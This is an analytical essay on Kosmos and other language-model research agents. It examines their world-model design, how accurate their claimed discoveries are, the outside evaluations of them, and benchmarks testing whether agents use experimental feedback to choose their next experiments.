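Kosmos changed course more clearly in a run on ageing mouse brains. It found that the gene Atp10a became less active with age in a vulnerable type of neuron. It checked whether related genes made up for the loss and found that nine of them were declining too. It then dropped that idea and proposed that the whole gene family was failing. The AI Scientist-v2, by contrast, kept the same hypothesis throughout a study.

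### A store of findings or a set of predictions?

Kosmos writes summaries into what the 2025 technical report calls a world model, then reads them back to propose tasks. Mitchener and colleagues call this a "context management strategy". This world model sounds more like a notebook than what the term usually means in artificial intelligence, which is a model that predicts what an action will do. A chess program has a world model in the usual sense if it can work out the position that follows a move.

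*How We Built Kosmos*, a May post by White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), uses "world model" in its usual sense: "the agent's predictions for the outcome of an experiment". Andrew White, who designed the world model, had discussed it in January in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Automating Science* (2026). He agreed that one can think of it as a memory system, but said that it also takes an input and returns predictions. He compared it to a Git repository, the shared folder in which programmers keep the current version of their code and a history of changes. When the interviewers asked how it works, he called the implementation "secret sauce".

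Both descriptions can be true, because a language model can use any store of findings to predict the next result if prompted to do so. For planning, it matters whether Kosmos makes such predictions before it chooses a task. If it did, it could favour tasks with uncertain outcomes, which is the idea behind expected information gain. It could also measure how reliable its predictions are by checking them against the results. White said that the team thinks about calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches actual success, but the technical report describes no step in which Kosmos predicts a result, scores the prediction or uses it to rank tasks.

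These accounts also omit how Kosmos organises the entries, what it does when two findings conflict, and how it chooses which ten tasks to propose. Edison's home page offers companies "custom world models" built on their own data, which again sounds like a store of information. Outsiders can describe what goes into the world model and what comes out, but not how it works.

### Is the world model better than 200 separate runs?

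None of the published tests isolates the effect of the world model. An ablation would give Kosmos the same objective, data and number of rollouts but remove the world model, so that no task could draw on another's findings. Mitchener and colleagues instead compared the same system after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. The scientists who had supplied the data counted more valuable findings in the longer runs. But a 20-cycle run also has about four times as many rollouts as a 5-cycle run, so more attempts alone could explain the gain, as with the AI Scientist-v2's larger trees.

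White says the team first built world models around literature searches alone, and these did not work well. The Latent Space show notes describe adding data analysis as the breakthrough. According to White, a literature search gives the system no experiment to run and learn from, while a dataset lets it test an idea. This is a plausible reason for including data analysis, but it doesn't show that the structured record is better than something simpler.

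A plain list of all the summaries would be a simpler alternative to the world model and is worth testing. If each summary is 300 words long, 200 summaries come to 60,000 words, which leading models in 2025 could read at once. A good study would compare no sharing, the plain list and the world model, and have scientists judge the reports without knowing which version produced them. If the plain list did as well as the world model, the benefit would come from sharing results and not from Edison's way of organising them. Si and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with and without feedback makes it likely that some form of sharing helps, but their task was scored automatically, unlike Kosmos's tasks.

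### The next analysis and the next experiment

Kosmos chose its analyses adaptively, but all of them used data that people had already collected. It could not fetch other public datasets or order new measurements, which limited what it could learn. In the notation of expected information gain, even a perfect analysis of a dataset D leaves the uncertainty H[p(θ | D)], which only new data can reduce.

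The data from the cooled mice illustrate that limit, because they recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, 30 minutes after the activation. A nucleotide can become more abundant because cells make more of it or because they use less. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that settling the matter would take measurements over time, so Kosmos could not rule out production from scratch. No analysis of these data could show that recycling protects the brain, either. A laboratory could test this by blocking recycling in cooled mice and seeing whether the protection disappears.

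Another of Kosmos's datasets came from a project that planned its experiments adaptively. Liu and colleagues studied how temperature, humidity and solvent vapour affect the making of perovskite solar cells. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to suggest the next conditions to try. They made new cells under those conditions, measured them and repeated the process. The optimisation program used no physics or published papers, but it chose experiments. Kosmos received the finished dataset and looked for patterns in it, without choosing any experiments.

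New data also protect against being misled by chance. Suppose a handling error gave one of the six cooled mice unusually high nucleotide readings. The error would raise the group's average in the first analysis, appear again when Kosmos compared nucleotides with their parts, and distort the correlations in the last step. The three analyses might then agree because they share one bad sample. Repeating the experiment with new mice would probably expose the mistake.

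The world model could make this problem worse, because a false lead in the shared record can generate further tasks. Rodriques and Hinks report that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes" or pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. In their experience this is more likely in longer runs, and they expect the value of a run would fall if it went on long enough.

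White seems to agree that analysis has limits. He told Latent Space that even a much better model would propose only a slightly cleverer first experiment, and that at some point people "just actually have to go measure things".

### The redesign of 2026

Edison soon rebuilt the system. *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026* (White, 2026), the slides from an April talk, introduced "Project Aries", which combined Kosmos's world model with a coding agent. By May the company was calling the result Kosmos and the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos".

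The old version assigned each task to a specialised agent with its own hand-made tools. The new one is a single agent that stays active between requests and has essentially one tool, running code. It works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with the software and files it needs. For a job such as a patent search, it calls a subagent, which runs in a separate sandbox but reads and writes the same files. A user can ask for ten literature searches, or for work on ten hypotheses at once.

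White and colleagues say they used special tools at first because language models could not write code well enough, but that by 2026 the models could. In his slides, White says that connecting the agent to a new database now mostly means writing more code, and that tool descriptions no longer fill up the model's context window. The system also improves whenever a better coding model comes out.

Other reasons came from how people used Kosmos. The old version treated every question as a research project. When someone asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin allergy tablets in one day, it built a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The new version discusses the approach first, can build a web page to show its progress, and accepts feedback while it works.

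FutureHouse had made the opposite choice with Robin, whose steps ran in a fixed order. A freer agent can choose an unusual next step, but the old cycle made Kosmos consult its record after every round of tasks, and White and colleagues don't say whether the new agent has to. Their post includes no test of the new version against the old one, and the new *Nature* paper it cites is about Robin.

### The four questions for both versions

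In both versions, results return to the system. In the 2025 version, these were results of analyses, and lessons from one run reached the next only through people. For example, after scientists noticed that Kosmos had miscalculated a measure of solar-cell quality, they added a warning to the data description for a later run. The 2026 version can also run its own computational experiments, but experiments on cells or animals still need a laboratory. In one example from White's slides, Kosmos is asked to rebuild a published model of how the body breaks down drugs, train it on a larger dataset and keep improving it until it beats the original. *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026) reports that Edison's staff and Kosmos together produced a model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents.

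Results also affect what Kosmos does next. The ageing-brain run is good evidence of this for the 2025 version, though only for analyses. In the 2026 version, improving a model step by step also requires responding to results. But staff directed the work on molecule diagrams, and the announcement doesn't separate their decisions from the agent's.

There is little evidence that either version plans ahead. In a run on Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos combined ten proteins into one score before it looked for the point at which they began to decline faster. The score was a preparatory step, of little use by itself, but it was part of a single analysis and did not require planning across cycles. Mitchener and colleagues don't describe any step in which the system weighs a task by what it would make possible later, or changes its choices as the remaining cycles run out. The new agent could in principle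 do both, since it can write itself a plan, but Edison has published no test of this.

People made many of the final choices for the 2025 version. They prepared the data and worded the objective, and Mitchener and colleagues found that both choices affected the direction of the research. Rodriques and Hinks add that the team often ran Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research. Five runs would produce 15 to 20 reports to choose from. So although Kosmos adapts its search within each run, using several runs means generating many reports and selecting among them.

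In the Alzheimer's case, people also selected among the reports from a single run. Kosmos went through 35 cycles and wrote reports after the 8th and the 35th. The researchers found the earlier reports more coherent, rewrote their titles and summaries, and had Kosmos produce a final report from the edited versions and the rollouts of all 35 cycles. In the 2026 version, a person can redirect the work at any point, so finding out who chose an experiment will require the record of the conversation as well as the report.

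## Kosmos's accuracy and its seven claimed discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues had experts check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They call these reports representative but don't explain how they picked them.

### Accurate statements and accurate conclusions

The experts judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages for each type of statement, but just one set of counts fits them.

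| Type of statement | What the experts did | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same data with their own code | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation, or synthesis | Judged whether it followed from the findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The accuracy figure for interpretation matters most for a claim of discovery, because the discovery is usually an interpretation. In the study of cooled mouse brains, the rise in nucleotides is a result of data analysis, but the claim that recycling caused it is an interpretation. The interpretation figure also comes from the smallest of the three samples, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 80 percent.

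An interpretation could pass this test and still be false, because the experts were told to assume that the findings behind it were correct and to judge only whether it was a reasonable inference. In one statement that failed, Kosmos presented a difference in membrane fats between cooled and warm mice as an adaptation to cold. The fats contained polyunsaturated fatty acids, which stay fluid in the cold, and their share was 31.0 percent in cooled mice and 30.0 percent in warm ones. The expert doubted that such a small change would matter and noted that the control mice fell in between.

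If a conclusion depends on one data analysis, one statement from the literature and one inference, and errors are independent, all three will be accurate about 41 percent of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). In the launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4 percent of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate, but that figure covers all three kinds of statement.

Mitchener and colleagues think the low score for interpretation is probably because Kosmos mistakes statistical significance for scientific value. They acknowledge that the study did not test whether Kosmos had chosen the analyses most likely to produce new insights. A high score is therefore not evidence that Kosmos plans its analyses well.

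### Two estimates of the labour saved

One estimate counts tasks. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers in an average run and two hours for each of the 166 data analyses:

$$1{,}500 \times 0.25 + 166 \times 2 = 707 \text{ hours}$$

At 174 working hours a month, this comes to 4.1 months.

The calculation counts all the work Kosmos did, whether or not it was useful. A specialist would rarely read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. The final reports cite 36 or fewer rollouts. If these are a typical mix of reading and analysis, they represent no more than about 126 hours of work, or three working weeks, under the same assumptions. Some of the uncited work was probably useful too.

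The other estimate comes from a survey of seven scientists who had supplied research objectives. On average, they estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months to produce, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.8 to 8.4 months for the average.

The survey asked how much calendar time the project would take and, in a separate question, how many full-time people would work on it. If one person works half-time on a finding for six months, the finding takes three months of labour. Rodriques and Hinks nevertheless describe the result as six months of work by a PhD or postdoctoral scientist.

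Rodriques and Hinks were sceptical of the number at first and looked for other evidence. Scientists had already made three of the seven discoveries, and the original work took about four months each time. Rodriques and Hinks concede they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on these findings. Kosmos also had an easier start, since it received prepared data and an objective from people who knew the data contained something worth finding.

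Neither estimate measures the value of Kosmos's findings. If a finding would take a laboratory six months, the survey counts it as six months of work even if it turns out to be wrong or unimportant. The estimates also leave out the time people spend preparing the data and looking for valuable findings in the reports, which Mitchener and colleagues say takes specialists a long time. Still, a run cost only $200 at launch, so Kosmos could be worth using even if it saved a week or two.

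### Findings and the number of cycles

Mitchener and colleagues also claim that the number of valuable findings grows linearly with the number of cycles. Scientists counted these findings after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. Three points are too few to tell a straight line from a curve that is beginning to flatten, and scientists could count a finding without anyone confirming that it was true.

Linear growth in the survey's time estimates can sound better than it is, because the estimates roughly doubled between cycles 5 and 20 while the number of cycles quadrupled. If 20 cycles are worth 6.1 months of work and 5 cycles are worth half that, the first five contributed about 0.6 months each and the next fifteen about 0.2 months each. The estimates may still lie on a straight line, but that line would start at about two months of work before Kosmos had run its first cycle.

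The scientists rated the findings after 20 cycles as moderately to completely novel. They rated novelty only for findings they had already judged valuable, so the ratings describe the best of the output.

### Seven discoveries in five classes

Mitchener and colleagues present one discovery from each of seven runs. Rodriques and Hinks count the last four as new contributions to science, although the technical report classes two of these as new support for existing discoveries.

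| Class | Kosmos's claim | Human check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced, unpublished or recent | Cooled mouse brains recycle more nucleotides | Matches the original study | Measurements over time |
| Reproduced, unpublished or recent | Humidity during heating largely determines how well perovskite solar cells work | Matches the original study | A test on new devices |
| Reproduced, already published | Neurons' numbers of connections follow log-normal distributions | Main findings match the original study | Close agreement on the fitted values |
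| Newly supported | The protein SOD2 protects against scarring of the heart | Same result from the same data | A laboratory test |
| Newly supported | A DNA variant lowers diabetes risk through the gene SSR1 | Other public data link the variant to SSR1 | A test of the proposed mechanism |
| New method | A way to date the decline of a group of proteins in Alzheimer's disease | Other data show a decline | A check of the timing in other data |
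| New finding | Ageing neurons lose a protection against immune cells | Similar gene activity in other mice and in people | A test of whether the neurons die this way |

The reproductions show that Kosmos can carry out a long analysis correctly, but people had guided it toward the findings. The solar-cell data covered five environmental measurements, so a random guess at the most important one would be right 20 percent of the time. But Kosmos did better than guess. It located the humidity above which devices fail, about 60 grams of water per cubic metre. It also found that the cells' current falls as solvent vapour rises, a relationship the researchers had not reported but later confirmed.

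The study of neurons' connections was public early enough that the language models might have seen it in training. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with older models and got the same main findings. But Kosmos's fitted averages for the number of partners per neuron correlated at only 0.46 with the published ones, even after the team excluded two of the eight datasets because Kosmos's fits to them made no sense.

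In the diabetes case, the objective given to Kosmos listed nearly all the components of its score for ranking variants, although Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos devised the score "without explicit instruction". One check of the score is also circular. High-scoring variants more often had support from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method for finding where proteins bind to DNA, but the score itself awards a point for that support.

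Kosmos also proposed that the variant works through a protein called ATF3. Its only evidence was one result with p = 0.042, found in a search for any of 12 such proteins. In 12 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong 40 percent of the time. The other public data support a role for SSR1 but not for ATF3.

The new method for Alzheimer's disease estimates when a decline speeds up. This is a standard statistical technique, but Mitchener and colleagues know of no earlier use of it to order events inside cells. Kosmos placed the point slightly after neurons begin to accumulate tau, the protein that forms tangles in the disease. In a separate dataset, the corresponding genes were less active in neurons with tangles than in neurons without them. This is evidence that the decline occurs, but comparing two groups can't show when it speeds up.

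### SOD2 and scarring of the heart

SOD2 (superoxide dismutase 2) is an antioxidant enzyme. Kosmos received public data on gene variants that affect blood protein levels and on variants that affect T1, a measurement from heart scans. T1 rises when scar tissue builds up in the heart muscle, though it also rises with swelling.

The objective required Kosmos to use Mendelian randomisation. People inherit gene variants largely at random, so a variant that raises SOD2 works somewhat like a trial that gives some people more of it. The estimated effect of SOD2 on T1 is the variant's effect on T1 divided by its effect on the SOD2 level. For example, if a variant raises SOD2 by 0.5 units and lowers T1 by 0.12, the estimate is −0.24.

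Kosmos estimated an effect of −0.231 for SOD2, and researchers analyzing the same data estimated −0.258. In both analyses, higher SOD2 was associated with less scarring, so Mitchener and colleagues' description of SOD2 as a "driver" of fibrosis is confusing. The significance threshold was corrected for about 1,420 tests. Kosmos and the researchers agreed on 31 of the 32 proteins that passed it, and both ranked SOD2 first.

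A false link can arise when one variant affects the protein and a neighbouring variant affects the heart. Kosmos tried to check for this with a colocalisation test, which estimates the probability that both signals come from the same variant. The test failed because of several data-handling errors. Instead of repairing it, Kosmos moved on to fine-mapping, a method for narrowing down which variant is responsible, and got a probability of 0.9999. The researchers' own test gave an even higher probability.

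Kosmos then proposed a mechanism in which a variant disrupts a site where miR-222, a small RNA that regulates genes, attaches to SOD2's messenger RNA. Current databases predict no miR-222 site at that position, so this part of the hypothesis has little support.

The human check shows that Kosmos did the statistics correctly, but it is weaker evidence that SOD2 in the blood protects the heart, because it used the same data and assumptions. The variant might instead act by changing SOD2 inside heart cells, with the blood level as a side effect, or through a neighbouring gene. Nauffal and colleagues, who produced the heart-scan data, had already reported a correlation between SOD2 and fibrosis, and earlier work in mice had studied the enzyme's role in the heart. Kosmos added genetic evidence that the relationship may be causal in people.

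### Ageing neurons and the "eat-me" signal

The run on ageing mouse brains produced the only discovery that Mitchener and colleagues classify as a new, clinically relevant finding. The data were measurements of gene activity in individual cell nuclei from 23 mice aged 6 to 28 months. The objective was to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where tau first accumulates, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere.

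Kosmos proposed that the decline of Atp10a and nine related genes in ageing neurons leads microglia, the brain's immune cells, to engulf those neurons. The genes encode flippases, enzymes that keep a fat called phosphatidylserine on the inner side of the cell membrane. When this fat appears on the outside, it signals microglia to engulf the cell. Kosmos also found that genes for detecting and engulfing such cells were more active in the microglia of older mice.

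The team checked the claim on three datasets by asking Edison's data-analysis agent to test it five times on each.

| Data | Runs that supported the claim |
|---|---|
| The original mice | 5 of 5 |
| Mice from another research group | 5 of 5, with smaller changes |
| People in an early stage of Alzheimer's disease and people without tangles in the cortex | 4 of 5 |

The data from other mice and from humans are better evidence than the repeated runs on the original mice. In people, flippase activity fell in the entorhinal cortex but not in a region that the disease reaches later, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the prompt stated the conclusion the agent was to test, which may have made agreement more likely.

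In aged mice, Atp10a was more active in the vulnerable neurons than in the resistant ones, which fits the explanation less well. The vulnerable neurons may depend more on Atp10a, but the published account includes no test of this.

All this evidence is about gene activity. Nobody has shown that the neurons display more phosphatidylserine, that microglia eat them for this reason, or that restoring flippases would save them. A laboratory could measure phosphatidylserine on the surface of neurons from old mice, then raise flippase levels and count how many neurons survive.

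In November 2025 Edison said that laboratory tests of this discovery and others, including SOD2, were under way. The company's May 2026 post on Kosmos, by White and colleagues, gives no results from those tests. It also gives no new figures for the rebuilt system's accuracy, so the 79.4 percent accuracy figure applies only to the 2025 version.

### How many runs produced the seven discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues don't say how many runs they made or how they chose the seven they featured. They must have made at least twelve: the seven featured runs, the repeat with older models, an earlier run on solar cells, and at least one preliminary run in each of three other cases. The true number may be much higher, because the company often repeated runs on the same objective and Kosmos often followed unproductive paths.

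The featured discoveries were also selected from within runs. At three or four accounts of a discovery per run, seven runs would produce 21 to 28 accounts, and the paper features seven. If one account in four holds up, a run with four accounts has a 68 percent chance of containing at least one that does, and two such runs together have a 90 percent chance. Choosing the best accounts is a sensible way to use Kosmos, but it makes seven good examples compatible with a modest success rate.

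Several scientists who worked on Kosmos later took part in a more open evaluation of a free system of the same kind. *OpenScientist* (2026), by Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, summarises every query from the testing period and gives the criteria for choosing the featured cases. The team ran one analysis of Alzheimer's blood tests ten times while improving the instructions. Some runs read empty cells as zeros and so counted people who had no brain scan as having a negative one. In another test, the team gave the system scrambled data, and it correctly rejected its earlier hypotheses. Kosmos's published evaluation did not include a scrambled-data test.

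The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Samuel Rodriques*, credits Kosmos with more than 10,000 novel scientific findings since its launch but does not define a finding. Reaching 10,000 would take roughly 2,500 to 3,300 runs if each account of a discovery counts as one finding, or 100 to 130 runs if each of the 25 or so claims in an account counts.

### Outside evaluations

The first outside test came within weeks of the launch. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) examined three hypotheses Kosmos had drawn from public data on radiation biology. They compared the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random choices from the same data, and concluded that one hypothesis was well supported, one uncertain and one false.

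The claim they called false was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The correlation across four cell lines was −0.40, the opposite of the expected direction, and 76 percent of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would arise by chance 8 percent of the time. The data could hardly have supported the hypothesis and can't refute it, so Kosmos was wrong to present it as a discovery.

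The uncertain result was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. Among 248 patients, it put pairs in the right order 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only 1.7 percent of random gene sets did as well. When measured by hazard ratio, 37 percent of random sets did as well or better. The hazard ratio depends on how widely a set's scores vary, so the ordering of patients is probably the fairer test.

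In the successful case, Kosmos had proposed two genes, CDO1 and OGT, as regulators of the radiation response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the activity of a group of genes that radiation switches on, and only 0.39 percent of random genes matched it. OGT did no better than a typical random gene.

This result is less impressive if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same data. Among 20,000 genes, 0.39 percent is 78, and any of them would have passed the test. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets and did no laboratory work. Testing CDO1 in new cell lines would show whether it predicts the response.

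In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave Kosmos the harder problem of finding public data and identifying what predicts that patients with inflammatory diseases will not respond to treatment. Kosmos apparently fetched the data itself. The version in the technical report could not do this, so they probably tested a later one.

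After about eight hours and 111 subtasks, Kosmos produced a polished report claiming several major discoveries. It had missed two highly relevant datasets, a serious omission in a field where studies often have only tens of patients. It had also treated two nearly identical datasets as independent, so a model trained on one could score well on the other without having learned anything that generalizes.

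The researchers then prepared a dataset themselves and ran Kosmos again. This time it tested its models properly, on groups of patients left out of training, but their average AUC was 0.510, almost exactly chance, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the human-led analysis. Gulluoglu and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tried too few types of model, though many of the genes it identified overlapped with theirs.

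The human result was also modest, and it may be slightly too high because the researchers included both of the nearly identical datasets among their four patient groups. Unless they removed the overlap, their test had the same flaw they had found in Kosmos's first run.

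## Do language-model agents use results to choose the next experiment?

Outside evaluators judged Kosmos's conclusions, and the evaluations in the papers on all four systems also mostly covered conclusions. Other researchers have tested how agents choose experiments, by changing or hiding the results an agent receives or by scoring each experiment it picks.

### Shuffled results

The cleanest test is in Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They used an existing genetics agent, which its own paper, *BioDiscoveryAgent*, describes as designing new experiments and reasoning about their outcomes. The agent looks for genes that, when switched off, change a property of a cell, such as how much of the immune signal interleukin-2 it makes. Laboratories had already measured more than 18,000 genes, so running an experiment meant looking up a gene in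 a table. Each of the five datasets had between 654 and 943 genes that counted as hits. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, 640 in all, and received the results of each round before choosing the next genes.

In the control runs, Gupta and colleagues replaced each gene's result with another gene's. The agent still saw the same mix of results in the same format, but the results no longer showed which genes were hits. An agent that learns from its results should find fewer hits in these runs. The table shows the average number of hits across the five datasets.

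| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Shuffling the results did not reduce the number of hits. If the five datasets are treated as independent, Claude's figures are compatible with true results adding at most about three hits, or 5 percent. The two small models are weaker evidence because they could hardly do the task. Picking genes at random found 30 hits, and Qwen found slightly fewer even with true results. Claude found many more than 30 with either true or shuffled results, so its advantage over random picking must have come from what it already knew about genes.

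Gupta and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, the method used in the solar-cell experiments whose data Kosmos analysed. A statistical model predicts the effect of each untested gene, and the method picks genes whose predictions are high or uncertain enough to be worth checking. They ran one version with a flexible model called a Gaussian process. They also ran a related method called linear UCB, which assumes a simpler relationship between a gene's description and its effect.

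In the main comparison, linear UCB found 84 hits on average and beat Claude on all five datasets. But it found only 45 when it used Llama's internal representations of genes. The Gaussian process averaged 48, almost entirely because of the interleukin-2 data, and did worse than random picks on the other four datasets. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in claiming that classical methods "consistently outperform" the agents. Still, linear UCB's result shows that the earlier outcomes contained useful information that the agents failed to use.

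### A newer model that did respond

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shuffled test at the biotechnology company Owkin and got a different result. The team used data from Cell Painting, which stains parts of a cell and measures thousands of features in the images. For each of ten image features, an agent looked for genes whose removal changed that feature. The agent chose 100 of about 8,000 genes per round for ten rounds, and the team repeated every search ten times.

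They also ran the agent with no results. Comparing true with shuffled results shows whether an agent responds to results, but it can overstate the value of the true ones because false results can mislead the agent. Comparing true with withheld results measures how much the results help.

| What the agent received | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
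| Shuffled results | not run | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, more measurements and a running list of hypotheses | not run | 31.4 |

With Sonnet 4.6, true results raised the number of hits by 44 percent, and the number rose for all ten features. A Gaussian-process search with true results found 19.5 hits, and random picks found 11.0. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian process used only a basic measure of similarity between genes, so a better version might have narrowed the gap.

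The gain from seeing results varied greatly between features. For one feature, the agent found 17.0 hits without results, 12.5 with shuffled results and 43.1 with true results. For another, it found 17.3, 17.7 and 21.2 respectively. Results helped most where hits were related to one another. When removing one part of a protein complex changed the feature, the agent tested the other parts of that complex. Robin did something similar when it followed one ROCK inhibitor with another. Such choices use feedback, but they are greedy and don't require planning beyond the next experiment.

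Sonnet 4.5 gained little, partly because about 45 percent of the genes it proposed after seeing results were real genes missing from the list of available ones. The program replaced these with random picks, which limited the gain regardless of how well the model learned from the results. The figure was 9 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Wainrib and colleagues caution that Sonnet 4.6 may also contain more biological knowledge or handle long prompts better, so better instruction-following may explain only part of the improvement.

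The agent also had help finding patterns. After each round, a program took a prefix of up to four letters from each successful gene's name and added the five most common prefixes to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, and the agent had instructions to look for them. A program could follow that hint without a language model by testing genes with those prefixes. The study didn't compare the agent with such a program, so we can't tell how much of the gain required Claude's knowledge of biology.

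### A smaller effect on more screens

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test at Genentech, using 20 published screens on topics ranging from drug resistance to immune signalling. Each screen covered almost the whole genome. Models again chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random picks. Five models ran both with the results of earlier rounds and with only a list of the genes they had already tried.

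| Model | With results | Without results | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 12% |

All five models did better when they saw results, so the finding that language models ignore feedback no longer holds. But the gains are small compared with what the models achieved without feedback. Gemini found more than four times as many hits as random picks before seeing any results. Its advantage was largest in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas a good learner's advantage should grow as results accumulate.

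Two features of the test may have made feedback look less useful than it is. First, the example prompt that Edwards and colleagues publish tells the model to use only its knowledge of biology and adds the earlier results near the end without advice on using them, whereas Owkin's prompt told the agent to exploit its successes. Second, although the screens date from after 2021, the papers reporting them could have been in the training data of models released in 2026. A model already trained on some of the hits would learn less from the results. Wainrib and colleagues concede that the same problem could have affected Owkin's public data.

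The gain from seeing results was therefore zero with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 to 12 percent in the Genentech test, and 44 percent in Owkin's. Newer models seem better at using results, though the prompt and the data matter too. All three groups compared the agents with algorithms, not biologists, so their tests don't show how much a human expert would gain from the same results.

### Letting an algorithm do part of the choosing

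Several groups have combined language models, which start with broad knowledge, with statistical methods, which learn more reliably from data. Gupta and colleagues asked a model for five promising genes per round and filled the rest of the batch with the most similar untested genes. With Claude 4 Sonnet, this method found 91 hits on average, compared with 59 when the same model chose the whole batch with access to a similarity search. When random genes replaced the model's five, the average fell to 48. The model's knowledge was therefore valuable, even though the model was poor at choosing whole batches.

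Edwards and colleagues trained a separate network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens. In the last stage of training, they rewarded it only for hits beyond those it would have found without seeing results. Rewarding all hits equally lowered the final score from 4.83 to 4.29. In one screen, AssayFormer had seen 24 hits among its first 300 genes. Its next batch of 100 contained 11 hits when it could use those results and 7 when it could not.

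AssayFormer alone scored about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model, which scored 4.81. The highest score, 5.67, came from using Gemini or GPT-5.6 Sol for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven. Two existing Bayesian methods that had to learn each screen from scratch scored 2.59 and 2.41, about level with Qwen3.6-27B and well below the stronger language models. Gupta's finding that a simple algorithm, linear UCB, beats a language model therefore did not hold for the best of the newer models on these screens.

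Giving a language model more control does not always help. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a model that edits the settings of a program for predicting protein measurements. Across 36 protein datasets, with up to 672 measurements each, the full system showed no detectable gain over random edits on the main measure. Repeated feedback also had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation. The study could not show that the methods were equally good, so a small benefit remains possible.

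Hybrids are also harder to test. *FGSS-BO* (2026) reports a comparison of true and shuffled results in a language-model optimiser, using a task on retinal cells grown from stem cells. The optimiser reached a slightly better final outcome with true results and made faster early progress with shuffled ones, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The shuffling affected only the written guidance. The statistical model inside the optimiser kept the true results, so the test can't show how the whole system would perform without them.

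### Scoring the experiment itself

An agent can do well in all these tests by knowing biology. In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) instead scored the experiments that agents chose. They wrote ten simulated environments based on scientific models from fields such as ecology and psychology, and let agents run up to ten experiments in each. They knew the equations behind every environment, so they could estimate the expected information gain of any experiment.

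In one environment, a disease spreads through a population, and the agent decides when to count the infected. Whatever the infection rate, almost nobody is infected at the very start and almost everybody is infected much later, so a count in between is far more informative about the rate.

The score, called regret, is the largest gain among 100 randomly generated experiments minus the gain of the agent's experiment, so lower is better. In the drug threshold example, testing a quarter of the way up the range instead of in the middle has a regret of 0.19 bits.

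Of six models, GPT-4o had the lowest regret and predicted well in several environments. Qwen2.5-32B also predicted well in some of them but had higher regret. An agent can therefore interpret data well without being good at choosing what to measure. More experiments usually improved predictions, but they made GPT-4o's worse in an environment about choosing between immediate and delayed rewards. Telling the models what an environment represented often didn't help, partly because they made strong assumptions and kept them when the data contradicted them.

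Gandhi and colleagues also tried OpenThinker, a family of models that others had trained to reason through mathematics and programming problems. These models predicted less accurately than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The OpenThinker models are small by 2026 standards and were trained on a narrow range of problems, so this result is weak evidence about current reasoning models. The regret scores compare the six models with one another, not with people. They also count only the immediate gain, so building the reporter cell line from the earlier example would score badly even when it is the best plan.

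*Model Discovery Agent* used seven of these environments to test a system that chooses experiments with Bayesian calculations. One baseline was a language model that made predictions from the data the system had collected. Since both had the same data, any difference in accuracy came from how they interpreted it. The opposite test would give one interpreter the data from experiments chosen by different agents, which would isolate the quality of the choices.

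### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Invented laws make it harder for a model to succeed from memory. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), particles move under a hidden force law, and the agent has a fixed number of rounds to find it. The agent places test particles, sets properties such as charge, and decides when to measure them. It can alternate between experimenting and proposing laws before committing to an answer. Its score depends on how well it predicts new trajectories and how closely its explanation matches a human-written answer.

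Suppose two candidate laws differ only at short range. Long-range measurements would fit both, no matter how many the agent took, so it has to notice the ambiguity and move its test particles closer together. This is a small example of adaptive planning, and knowledge of real physics could even hinder the agent.

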